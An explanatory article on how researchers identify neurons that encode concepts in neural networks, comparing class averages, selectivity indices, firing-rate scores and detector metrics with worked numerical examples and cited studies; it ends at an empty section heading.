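# How researchers find the neurons that encode a concept, and what the methods can show

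## Neurons, concepts and four meanings of "encode"

An artificial neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. Training adjusts the network to improve its outputs, and nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should mean. Some of them still match categories that people have words for. For example, one is high when a photograph contains a bus, and another is high when text is in French. Neuron interpretation, also called neuron identification, is the branch of AI research that looks for such matches.

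Researchers use several methods to find the neurons that encode a concept such as "bus". They compare a neuron's average value on bus pictures with its average on all other pictures, or score how well the neuron works as a bus detector. They also train a small classifier on the values of many neurons and inspect which ones it relies on, or change a neuron's value and see how the output changes. These methods often pick different neurons for the same concept, partly because "encode" can mean at least four different things.

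### What a neuron is

A network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. A neuron (many papers write "unit") is one of these computed numbers, and its value on a given input is its activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which three neurons in one layer have the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weights connecting them to a neuron in the next layer are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6 = 0.666. A rule called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations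 change with every input. A neuron is "hidden" if it belongs to neither the input layer nor the output layer.

In a convolutional network, a common type of image model, the word "neuron" usually refers to a filter, a small set of weights that the network slides across the whole image. A filter produces a value at every position, so its output is a map rather than a single number. (Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the map a "channel" and reserve "neuron" for one position in it.) To get one activation per image, researchers pool the map by taking its average or its largest value. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, did this with a layer of 256 filters, each producing a 6-by-6 grid. They kept the largest value in each grid, which gave them 256 numbers per image. Pooling discards where in the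 image the filter responded, but in their tests this reduced accuracy only slightly.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron has an activation at every token. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron. By that definition, one layer of the language model BERT-base has 768 neurons. If a concept applies to a whole sentence rather than a word, researchers combine each neuron's activations across the sentence.

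### Concepts and probing datasets

A concept is a human category. For text, Sajjad and colleagues give examples such as words ending in "ed", gerunds and names of cities. Before researchers can compare a concept with an activation, they have to turn it into a rule for labelling inputs. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) define a concept as a function c(x) that gives the probability that the concept is present in input x. With human labels, c(x) is 1 for inputs that have the concept (positives) and 0 for those that don't (negatives). The neuron is a function f(x) of the same inputs.

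Researchers record activations on a finite set of labelled inputs, the probing dataset, because they can't run a network on every possible input. The results depend heavily on the choice of negatives, the inputs that are not examples of the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) uses every word in the corpus outside the concept as a negative. Suppose the concept is place names and a neuron responds to capital letters. The neuron will look like a place-name neuron if the negatives are all other words, since most of those are lower-case, but not if the negatives are surnames, which are also capitalized.

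*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with apples. An experimenter looking for the brain response that represents ripeness uses a variety whose ripe apples tend to be red and whose unripe ones are green. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. The remedy is to use a variety that can be ripe and still green. Yan and colleagues imagine a case with higher stakes, in which a chest X-ray model bases its pneumonia prediction on a neuron thought to represent lung opacity, but the neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital.

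### Two directions of search

Researchers can start from a concept and rank neurons by how well they match it, which Sajjad and colleagues call "Neuron Search", or start from a neuron and look for the concept that best describes it, which they call "Concept Search". Pohl and colleagues note that neuroscientists do both: some start with faces and look for the part of the brain that represents them, while others start with a cell in the visual cortex and look for the patterns that make it fire.

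Researchers can use a single score for the similarity between f and c to search for the best neuron for a concept or the best concept for a neuron, but the two searches can give different answers. The neuron that ranks first for "dog" may be best described by "fur", because it also responds to cats and coats and the network has no better neuron for dogs. Some neuron will rank first for "dog" even in a network that has only been trained on traffic signs, so the ranking alone can't establish that any neuron encodes dogs.

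### One cell or many

Researchers asked whether single neurons stand for single things before today's neural networks existed. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the best-known form of the question to a 1969 lecture at MIT, where the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told a joke about a fictional surgeon who cures a patient of his troubled relationship with his mother by cutting out the brain cells that encode her. The surgeon then moves on to "grandmother cells", a term that became the standard name for hypothetical neurons that each respond to one specific, complex thing. The opposing view is that the brain represents each thing across many cells, none of which identifies it alone.

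Recordings from human patients later revived the idea of the grandmother cell. Some neurons responded to different pictures of one celebrity and even to the written name. Barwich still considers the idea a failure, partly because such cells also respond to associated things. Cells that fired for Jennifer Aniston, for example, also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Barwich prefers "sparse coding", in which a small group of cells is active for each thing. Roy (2020) disputes that the grandmother cell is a failed idea, in a commentary with the same title as Barwich's article.

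Researchers still disagree about whether concept cells follow learned associations or shared visual features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, show a cell that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone, who appeared in the *Rocky* films with both. They take this as a sign of learned association, and object that the study behind the visual-features account showed each picture only once. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. Any of the neurons that stayed silent might have responded to something the experimenters didn't show, and better recording can't remove that limit.

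In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron on as many images as they like, so the question should be easier to settle. Agrawal and colleagues set a strict standard, under which a grandmother filter for cats must fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else. Even if the ten images that activate a filter most strongly are all cats, the filter may fail this standard, because it might respond weakly to other cats. In the image network they studied, a few filters came close, but telling classes apart mostly required several filters firing together. Six years later, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found that researchers still disagreed, possibly because they were studying different networks or using measures of selectivity that are not comparable.

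Researchers still study single neurons in language models too, even though a network may store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap (superposition). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, grant that concepts need not line up with individual neurons. But they found that they could control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement with about a hundred neurons, which is far more than one neuron per concept but a very small part of a language model.

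### Four claims

Someone who says "this neuron encodes dogs" may mean any of the following.

- *Difference*: the neuron's activation differs on average between dogs and other inputs.
- *Decodability*: one can tell from the activation whether the input is a dog.
- *Use*: the network relies on the neuron in whatever it does about dogs.
- *Exclusivity*: the neuron stands for dogs and for nothing else.

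Evidence for one claim on the list does not carry over to the next. For example, a difference in averages does not guarantee decodability. Suppose the residents of two streets are equally well off, except that a billionaire lives on one of them. Average wealth differs enormously between the streets, but for nearly every resident, knowing their wealth won't tell you which street they live on.

Anyone can read the temperature off a thermometer on a kitchen wall, but if the boiler is controlled by a thermostat in the hall, the heating carries on when the thermometer breaks. Information can therefore be decodable without being used. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make this point about both brains and machines in *Use and usability*, where they argue that an internal state can hold highly relevant information in an easily decoded form and still play no part in behaviour. Pohl and colleagues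 give the example of a brain area that picks up activity from a neighbouring area only through spillover.

A model can use a neuron for a concept even if the neuron isn't exclusive to it. Similarly, a household uses its doorbell to collect parcels, and if someone cuts the wire, parcels go back to the depot. But neighbours and children selling raffle tickets also ring the bell, so a ring doesn't always mean that a parcel has arrived.

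Conversely, a concept can be decodable from a neuron's activation even when the mean activation is the same with and without the concept. Similarly, you can tell from a thermometer whether a room is comfortable, even if the uncomfortable rooms, some freezing and some stifling, have the same average temperature as the comfortable ones.

Decodability also depends on the decoder. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a usable format. By convention, a format often counts as usable if a linear decoder, which only weights and adds the activations, can read the information.

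Pohl and colleagues give two of these ideas a mathematical form. Write H(s) for the uncertainty about a feature s before one looks at the neural response r, H(r) for the overall variability of the response, and I(s;r) for the amount by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)  and  specificity = I(s;r) / H(r).

Sensitivity is close to decodability because it equals 1 when the response is enough to identify the feature s without error. Specificity is closer to exclusivity because it falls when anything besides s affects the response. A response that separates dogs from everything else without error, but also varies with the lighting, has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity below 1. Medical testing uses the same two words for different quantities. Neither formula measures use, so Pohl and colleagues want interventions to test for it. They cite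 an experiment in which electrically stimulating motion-sensitive neurons shifted the direction of motion that subjects reported.

Which of these claims deserve the word "represent" depends partly on its definition, and definitions differ. The loosest one that Baker and colleagues discuss would count a person's heart rate as representing their excitement. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must change the role the concept plays in the prediction. The psychologist Bowers, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, requires a unit that codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. Baker and colleagues don't choose a single definition, because different research projects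 need different notions. That seems right, as long as evidence for a loose claim isn't presented as evidence for a strict one.

### Four neurons in numbers

A small invented network shows how far the claims can come apart. Its probing dataset has 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are positives (c = 1) and 900 are negatives (c = 0). Something irrelevant to the concept varies as well; call it e and think of it as lighting. It is +1 on half of the positives and half of the negatives, and −1 on the rest. The layer of interest has four neurons:

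- A is 1 on positives and 0 on negatives.
- B is 8 + 4c + 4e.
- C is 10 on ten of the positives, five in each lighting, and 0 on everything else.
- D is 10 + 4e.

The next layer reads B minus D and ignores A and C.

| Inputs | Number | A | B | C | D | B − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives, e = +1, C active | 5 | 1 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Positives, e = +1, C silent | 45 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
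| Positives, e = −1, C active | 5 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Positives, e = −1, C silent | 45 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Negatives, e = +1 | 450 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 14 | −2 |
| Negatives, e = −1 | 450 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −2 |

Neuron A matches the concept perfectly, but nothing downstream depends on it. Neuron C never fires on negative examples, but it fires on only 10 of the 100 positive ones.

Neuron B responds to both the concept and the lighting. Under the same lighting, its activation is always higher for a positive than for a negative. But a brightly lit negative (12) activates it more than a dimly lit positive (8), so no single cut-off on B separates the two classes. A lookup table would separate them, since 16 and 8 occur only on positives and 12 and 4 only on negatives.

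Neuron D takes the value 14 on half of each class and 6 on the other half, so by itself it carries no information about the concept. But subtracting D from B cancels the lighting: (8 + 4c + 4e) − (10 + 4e) = 4c − 2. The next layer then receives 2 for every positive and −2 for every negative. Without D, it would have only B, with the lighting still mixed in, so the network does use D for the concept.

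## Class averages and selectivity indices

The simplest score for a neuron is its average activation on the inputs that have the concept. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, averaged each neuron's activation over the inputs in each class and kept the neurons with the highest averages as representatives of that class. They wanted to study which neurons fire together, and very active neurons were a reasonable place to start.

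Ranking neurons by their average activation on positives is a poor way to find neurons that encode a concept. In the invented four-neuron network, the averages on positives are 12 for B, 10 for D, and 1 for both A and C. D comes second, even though it takes the same values with and without the concept. A high average on bus pictures may only mean that the neuron has high activation on all pictures.

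### The difference in means

Subtracting the average on negatives removes this problem:

difference in means = average on positives − average on negatives.

D now scores 10 − 10 = 0 and drops to the bottom. B scores 12 − 8 = 4, while A and C each score 1 − 0 = 1. A neuron that goes quiet when the concept is present has a negative difference, so researchers often rank neurons by the size of the difference and ignore its sign. (The differences for all the neurons in a layer also form a direction, which can serve as a simple probe.)

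B ranks above A only because its activations are larger. Suppose someone multiplies all the weights leading into A by 10 and divides all the weights leading out of it by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, but A's difference in means rises from 1 to 10, which puts A above B. To make neurons comparable, researchers can divide each difference by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations over the whole probing dataset.

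| Neuron | Mean on positives | Mean on negatives | Difference | Standard deviation | Difference ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4.18 | 0.96 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |

A has by far the highest standardised score, and its 3.3 is the maximum possible when a tenth of the inputs are positives. (Multiplying the last column by 0.3, the square root of 0.1 × 0.9, gives the ordinary correlation between neuron and concept, which is 1 for A.) The standardised score also separates A from C. They have the same raw difference because A fires on every positive, while C fires on only one in ten but ten times as strongly.

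### More than two labels

Many attributes have more than two values. A noun can be masculine, feminine or neuter, for example. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, extended the difference in means to such cases with a ranking they call Probeless. If q(z) is a neuron's average activation on words with label z, its score is

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over all pairs of labels z and z′.

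With two labels, Probeless ranks neurons by the difference in means. With three, the score depends only on the highest and lowest averages. A neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 4 and a neuron with averages of 0, 2 and 4 both score 8 (counting each pair once), although the first separates one gender from the other two and the second has a different average for each. Probeless therefore finds neurons that are sensitive to gender, but researchers have to look at the averages to learn which gender a neuron is associated with.

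Antverg and Belinkov compared Probeless with two rankings that rely on trained classifiers. They argue for averages partly because Probeless is simple to run, requiring only averaging and sorting. A classifier can also memorise which words carry which label. If it learns that "the" is a determiner simply by recognising the word, its high accuracy reveals little about how the language model represents parts of speech. Probeless has nothing to train, so it can't learn the task itself, but the choice of words still affects its results. If "was" makes up most of the past-tense sample, the past-tense average will mostly describe "was".

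They ran the three rankings on a multilingual version of BERT, with 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages, and the Probeless lists agreed most across languages. For singular versus plural, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons out of 768, where two random lists would share about 13. This suggests that the averages pick up something stable. Some of the agreement could come from scale, because the formula uses raw activations, and a neuron whose activation varies unusually widely can rank high for any attribute in any language.

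### The class selectivity index

Another way to deal with scale is to divide the difference by the sum of the two averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, took this idea from neuroscience and defined the class selectivity index as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on the other classes. They pooled the maps of convolutional filters by averaging. The index is 0 if the neuron has the same average for every class, and 1 if it is active for only one class.

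In the example, A and C both have an index of 1, B has (12 − 8) / (12 + 8) = 0.2, and D has 0. B ranked first by raw difference but ranks third by the index. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a constant leaves the index unchanged, but adding a constant does not. If B's activations were all lower by 4, its averages would be 8 and 4 and its index would rise to 0.33, although B would carry the same information. Neither change affects the standardised difference.

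The index also stays between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative. Morcos and colleagues used ReLU, which guarantees this. In a network that allows negative activations, a neuron with averages of 1 and −0.9 would have a meaningless index of 1.9 / 0.1 = 19.

Papers differ on how they define "the rest". Morcos and colleagues first compute an average for each class and then describe μ_rest as the mean across all the other classes, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, use similar wording. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron never fires.) *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* instead averages over all the images outside the class. The two versions agree if the classes are the same size, but otherwise they can differ widely. For example, if a neuron averages 6 on buses, 4 on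 900 pictures of cars and 0 on 100 pictures of boats, averaging over images gives a rest of 3.6 and an index of 0.25, while averaging over classes gives a rest of 2 and an index of 0.5.

An index of 1 only requires a neuron to be silent outside its preferred class. C has an index of 1 even though it misses 90 of the 100 positives. A neuron that fired on only one image in the entire dataset would also have an index of 1. The study of object detectors concluded that the index gives misleadingly high estimates of selectivity in AlexNet, an image network from 2012.

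A low index can mislead too, because a neuron with a little information about every class gets one, as Morcos and colleagues point out. They also measured mutual information, the quantity I(s;r) in the formulas for sensitivity and specificity, in networks with and without batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training. Batch normalization lowered the neurons' selectivity but raised their mutual information. Anyone looking only at the index would have wrongly concluded that it made the neurons less informative about the classes.

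### Activation profiles

When there are many groups, it is convenient to compare them all with the same baseline. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) does this with neuron activation profiles. A group's profile lists each neuron's average activation on that group minus its average over all inputs. Neuron B averages 8.4 over all 1,000 inputs, so its entry is 12 − 8.4 = 3.6 in the positives' profile and 8 − 8.4 = −0.4 in the negatives' profile.

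The size of a group affects its profile. B's entry of 3.6 is the difference in means, 4, multiplied by the share of inputs outside the group, 0.9. If half of the inputs were positives, the entry would be 2, because a larger group moves the baseline closer to its own mean.

Krug and Stober used profiles to look for demographic bias in three image networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. Developers often build new systems on top of such networks, and those systems may inherit any bias the networks contain. Krug and Stober probed the networks with FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled with seven racial categories, nine age bands and two genders, which makes 126 combined groups. The largest group had 2,972 photographs and the smallest had 22. They used at most 640 photographs from each group, which makes the baseline fairer but doesn't make an average over 22 photographs more reliable.

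The researchers drew the profiles as maps, placing filters with similar activations close together and colouring them from blue (below the baseline) to red (above it). They also trained linear classifiers on the same layers. Age groups were the easiest to tell apart. The networks distinguished some ethnicities less strongly, and genders mainly among the middle-aged. None of the three networks had learned to predict these labels, so the differences arose as a by-product of learning to recognise other things. The neurons' responses are harder to interpret, because photographs of people over 70 may also show more glasses, or different clothes and backgrounds.

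### How often a neuron fires

One can also ignore the size of the activation and count how often it is above zero. In the example, the firing rate on positives is 100% for A and 10% for C, so it distinguishes them where the raw difference and the index cannot. But firing rates don't detect B, because B is above zero on every input and the concept changes only the size of its activation.

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared four scores of this kind. They studied models that take in speech and answer in text, and looked for neurons specific to emotions such as anger. For each neuron and emotion e, they computed the firing rate P(e), the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is positive, using only recordings whose emotion the model had recognised correctly. The four scores are:

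- *Firing rate*: P(e) itself.
- *Entropy*: how evenly the neuron's firing is spread over the emotions. One divides each P(e) by the sum of the rates to get shares p(e), and computes −Σ p(e) log p(e). Low entropy means that the firing is concentrated on few emotions.
- *Mean deviation*: the distance between P(e) and the neuron's average rate across emotions, in either direction.
- *Margin*: the neuron's rate for its best emotion minus its rate for the second-best. It counts only towards the best emotion.

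Zhao and colleagues call the mean deviation "Mean Activation Difference", although it is a difference in firing rates, not activation values. Four invented neurons show how the scores differ in a search for anger neurons.

| Neuron | Anger | Joy | Neutral | Sadness | Entropy (bits) | Mean deviation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
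| F | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| G | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.92 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 0.20 | 0 |

Selecting by firing rate gives E, which is nearly always on. Selecting by entropy gives F, even though it almost never fires, because entropy depends only on the proportions between a neuron's rates. Mean deviation and margin both give G. They give different results for H, which fires for both anger and joy, and for neurons that fire less for one emotion than for the others. A neuron with a rate of 0.1 for anger and 0.7 for the other three emotions has a mean deviation of 0.45 for anger, higher than any neuron in the table, but its margin for anger is zero.

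To compare the scores, Zhao and colleagues set the activations of the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion to zero and measured the change in accuracy. If a score is good, removing the neurons it selects should reduce accuracy on that emotion but not on the others. The table gives the change in percentage points for the target emotion, followed by the average change when the neurons were selected for a different emotion. Before the intervention, the models' accuracy was between 45% and 65%, depending on the dataset.

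| Score | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | 0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | 1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Mean deviation | −13.1 / 0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin | −13.5 / 1.8 | −11.7 / 0.4 | −14.6 / 0.7 |
| Random neurons | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

In Audio Flamingo 3, disabling the neurons selected by firing rate reduced accuracy the most, but it did so equally for all emotions. These were probably neurons like E, which the model needs for everything. Entropy mostly selected neurons that the models didn't need. The two scores that compare an emotion with other emotions were clearly better, and they performed similarly. The margin was more specific in two models, and mean deviation was slightly more specific in the third. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the neurons selected by these two scores,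 accuracy on the target emotion rose by about 2 to 3 points.

*Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies the same four scores to models that produce speech. It changes the margin score by giving a neuron minus infinity, instead of zero, for every emotion except the one it responds to most. This stops the method from filling its quota of anger neurons with neurons that fire more for joy.

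### What an average hides

B's averages, 12 on positives and 8 on negatives, don't show how its activations are distributed. The lighting splits the positives into 16s and 8s, and B is exactly 12 only on negatives. Standardising doesn't solve this, because it accounts for the spread of the activations but not the shape of their distribution. B and C have nearly equal standardised scores, 0.96 and 1.0, although B responds to the lighting as well as the concept and C misses most of the positives. A histogram of each neuron's activations, with positives and negatives in different colours, would show both problems.

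A more serious problem arises when the groups also differ in something other than the concept, like the colour of the ripe apples. The example avoids this by balancing the lighting in both groups, but real datasets are seldom balanced this way. Suppose three quarters of the positives were brightly lit, while the negatives stayed half bright and half dim. D's average on positives would rise from 10 to 12, and its difference in means from 0 to 2. D would then outrank A, the only neuron that matches the concept perfectly. If the lighting is known, researchers can correct for it by computing the difference separately for bright and dim inputs, where D scores zero again, but they can't do this for a difference that nobody has labelled.

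Even with labels, the data may not allow researchers to separate two explanations. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) used the margin to find emotion neurons separately in eight languages. The lists for two languages usually had an IoU below 0.10, meaning that fewer than a tenth of the neurons on at least one list were on both. This is low, though well above the roughly 0.0025 expected for random lists of that size. The low overlap may reflect differences between the recordings, rather than differences in how the models represent anger in, say, Polish and Urdu. Each language came from a single collection, with its own speakers, microphones and instructions, and some collections used actors while others used natural speech. Similarity between the neurons' responses followed the distinction between acted and natural speech at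 least as closely as it followed how related the languages were. To separate the effect of language from that of acting, the researchers would need at least one language with both acted and natural recordings.

### Ranges of activation

A neuron can respond to several concepts at different strengths, and one average per concept doesn't show whether those responses are distinct. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) plotted the full distribution of activations for each concept in language models. In GPT-2, each news topic gave a roughly bell-shaped curve. Neurons 480 and 675 were both among the top 5% for all four topics, but the curves for neuron 480 were partly separate, while those for neuron 675 lay on top of each other.

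The paper presents such shared neurons as evidence that neurons are polysemantic. The top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. The ranking method probably accounts for some of this overlap, because it uses the size of the activation without subtracting anything. A neuron like D, which has high activations on everything, would make both lists without encoding either concept.

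They then tried to use this separation in a method called NeuronLens, which sets a neuron to zero only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept. They compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on every input, using half of the neurons in one layer of GPT-2. Both methods nearly destroyed the model's ability to recognise the target news topic, with accuracy falling by 85 points with ranges and 87 with full removal. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 6 points with ranges and 16 with full removal. But the probability that the model gave to the correct answer on those other topics fell by 22 points with ranges and only 16 with full removal.

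In Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model, the method protected other concepts much less. On a task with 14 categories, accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points with ranges and by 91 with full removal. One likely reason is that the range is wide. If the activations for two concepts follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart, the range for one concept still contains about 69% of the activations for the other. The averages would have to be almost five standard deviations apart for the range to leave 99% of those activations untouched.

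## Scoring a neuron as a detector of a concept

Researchers treat a neuron as a detector to find out how many bus pictures it misses and how many other pictures activate it just as strongly, which an average can't show. They choose a threshold, count the neuron as firing whenever its activation is above the threshold, and check how often the firing coincides with the concept.

### Scores at one threshold

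Five scores are common:

- *Recall*: the share of positives on which the neuron fires.
- *False-alarm rate*: the share of negatives on which it fires.
- *Precision*: the share of its detections (the inputs on which it fires) that are positives.
- *Informedness*: recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a neuron that fires equally often with and without the concept.
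- *IoU*: the number of positives on which the neuron fires, divided by the number of inputs that are positive, make the neuron fire, or both.

Neuron B in the invented network takes the value 16 on brightly lit positives, 12 on brightly lit negatives, 8 on dim positives and 4 on dim negatives. Its scores depend heavily on where the threshold falls among these values.

| Threshold on B | Positives detected | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Informedness | IoU |
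|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 12 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just below 12 | 50 | 450 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Just below 8 | 100 | 450 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

Lowering the threshold from just above 12 to just below it adds 450 false alarms and reduces IoU from 0.5 to 0.09. Informedness is the same in the first and last rows, even though every detection in the first row is correct and more than four in five in the last row are wrong.

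Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold by looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. They measure precision as the share of these inputs, say the top ten, that have the concept. A, B and C all score 100%. But 100 inputs have the concept and the score covers only ten of them, so it can't distinguish A from C, which misses the other 90.

### Scores across all thresholds

AUROC is the probability that a random positive activates the neuron more than a random negative, with ties counted as half. It stands for the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. For B, the bright half of the positives rank above every negative, while the dim half rank above only the dim negatives, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. For C, the ten active positives rank above every negative and the other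 90 tie with every negative, so its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A neuron that carries no information about the concept scores 0.5. A neuron that activates less on every positive than on any negative scores 0, and it is as informative as one that scores 1.

Average precision is also computed by lowering the threshold step by step, but it averages the precision at each step, weighted by the share of positives that step adds. B picks up its first 50 positives with a precision of 1, and the other 50 only when it fires on 550 inputs, with a precision of 100/550, or 0.18. Its average precision is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.59. An uninformative neuron scores the share of positives in the dataset, here 0.10.

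Mutual information, the amount by which a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the concept, needs no threshold. With 100 positives among 1,000 inputs, that uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the activations of A and B each remove all of it. B does as well as A because each of its activation values occurs in only one class. Real activations rarely repeat exactly, so researchers usually have to group them into bins or smooth them, and the estimate depends on the binning or smoothing they choose.

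| Neuron | Top-ten precision | Best informedness | Best IoU | AUROC | Average precision | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| B | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| C | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

C and D have the same IoU because a neuron that fires on every input gets an IoU equal to the share of positives. None of these scores can show that the network depends on D to cancel the lighting, since each is computed from one neuron at a time.

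### The search for object detectors in AlexNet

In 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* compared several of these scores on the same neurons. The researchers ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly, so the network as a whole had recognised any image that a single neuron missed. They examined 233 filters in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 neurons in the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the one after that (fc7).

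By some measures the neurons looked highly selective. In fc7, 1,487 of them, about two thirds, had a class selectivity index above 0.9. For 14 neurons in that layer, more than 90% of the 60 images that activated the neuron most belonged to one category. Zhou and colleagues had earlier called a neuron an object detector if this share was above 75%.

The researchers also measured recall at the lowest threshold that excluded every image from other categories. No neuron scored above 0.08. The highest-scoring neuron, fc7.255, responded to Monarch butterflies, which made up 97% of the 60 images that activated it most. But at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. A score of 1 would meet the strictest standard, that every member of a category activates the neuron more than any non-member does. Some of the same researchers had found neurons that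 met this standard, including one for the letter "j", in much smaller recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words.

Another Monarch neuron, fc6.1199, had 59 Monarchs among its top 60 images and a selectivity index of 0.92. But its activations on Monarchs ranged from 0 to 95, and 72 of the 1,241 Monarchs didn't activate it at all. The paper also objects that only 59 of the 1,241 activated it strongly enough to be in the top 60. Even a perfect detector could have only 60 Monarchs there, so the objection applies less to the neuron than to the top-60 score, which leaves out the neuron's responses to the other 1,182 Monarchs.

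The researchers also tested generated images. In activation maximization, a program creates pictures that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and people try to recognise what the neuron responds to. For each of 3,299 neurons, five or six paid volunteers looked at a panel of 100 such pictures, said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so. At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object for 59% of the neurons in the output layer, where each neuron stands for a category by design, but for only 4.3% of the neurons in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6.

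Even when the volunteers agreed that a hidden neuron's pictures showed an object, the object matched the category of the neuron's most activating photograph only 34% of the time in conv5 and 23% in fc6, compared with 95% in the output layer. The conv5 figure is rough because it comes from about 11 filters. For one of the conv5 filters, people answered "dogs" and the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the selectivity index favoured "monitor". The volunteers were told to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so many of the other neurons may have responded to something recognisable that wasn't an object.

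The researchers re-examined three "bus" neurons from GoogLeNet and VGG-16 to see whether newer networks had better detectors. Network Dissection, which compares a filter's map with the pixels that people labelled as a concept, had ranked these neurons as the best bus detectors in their networks.

| Network and training data | Mean on buses | Mean on other images | Class selectivity index | Precision in top 60 |
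|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0% |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 27% |
| VGG-16, scenes | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 53% |

All three responded more to buses on average, but none came near 75% precision. Differences in labeling may explain part of the disagreement. Network Dissection counts a bus in the background of a street scene as a bus, while each ImageNet photograph has only one label, which may name something else in the scene.

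### What rarity does to precision

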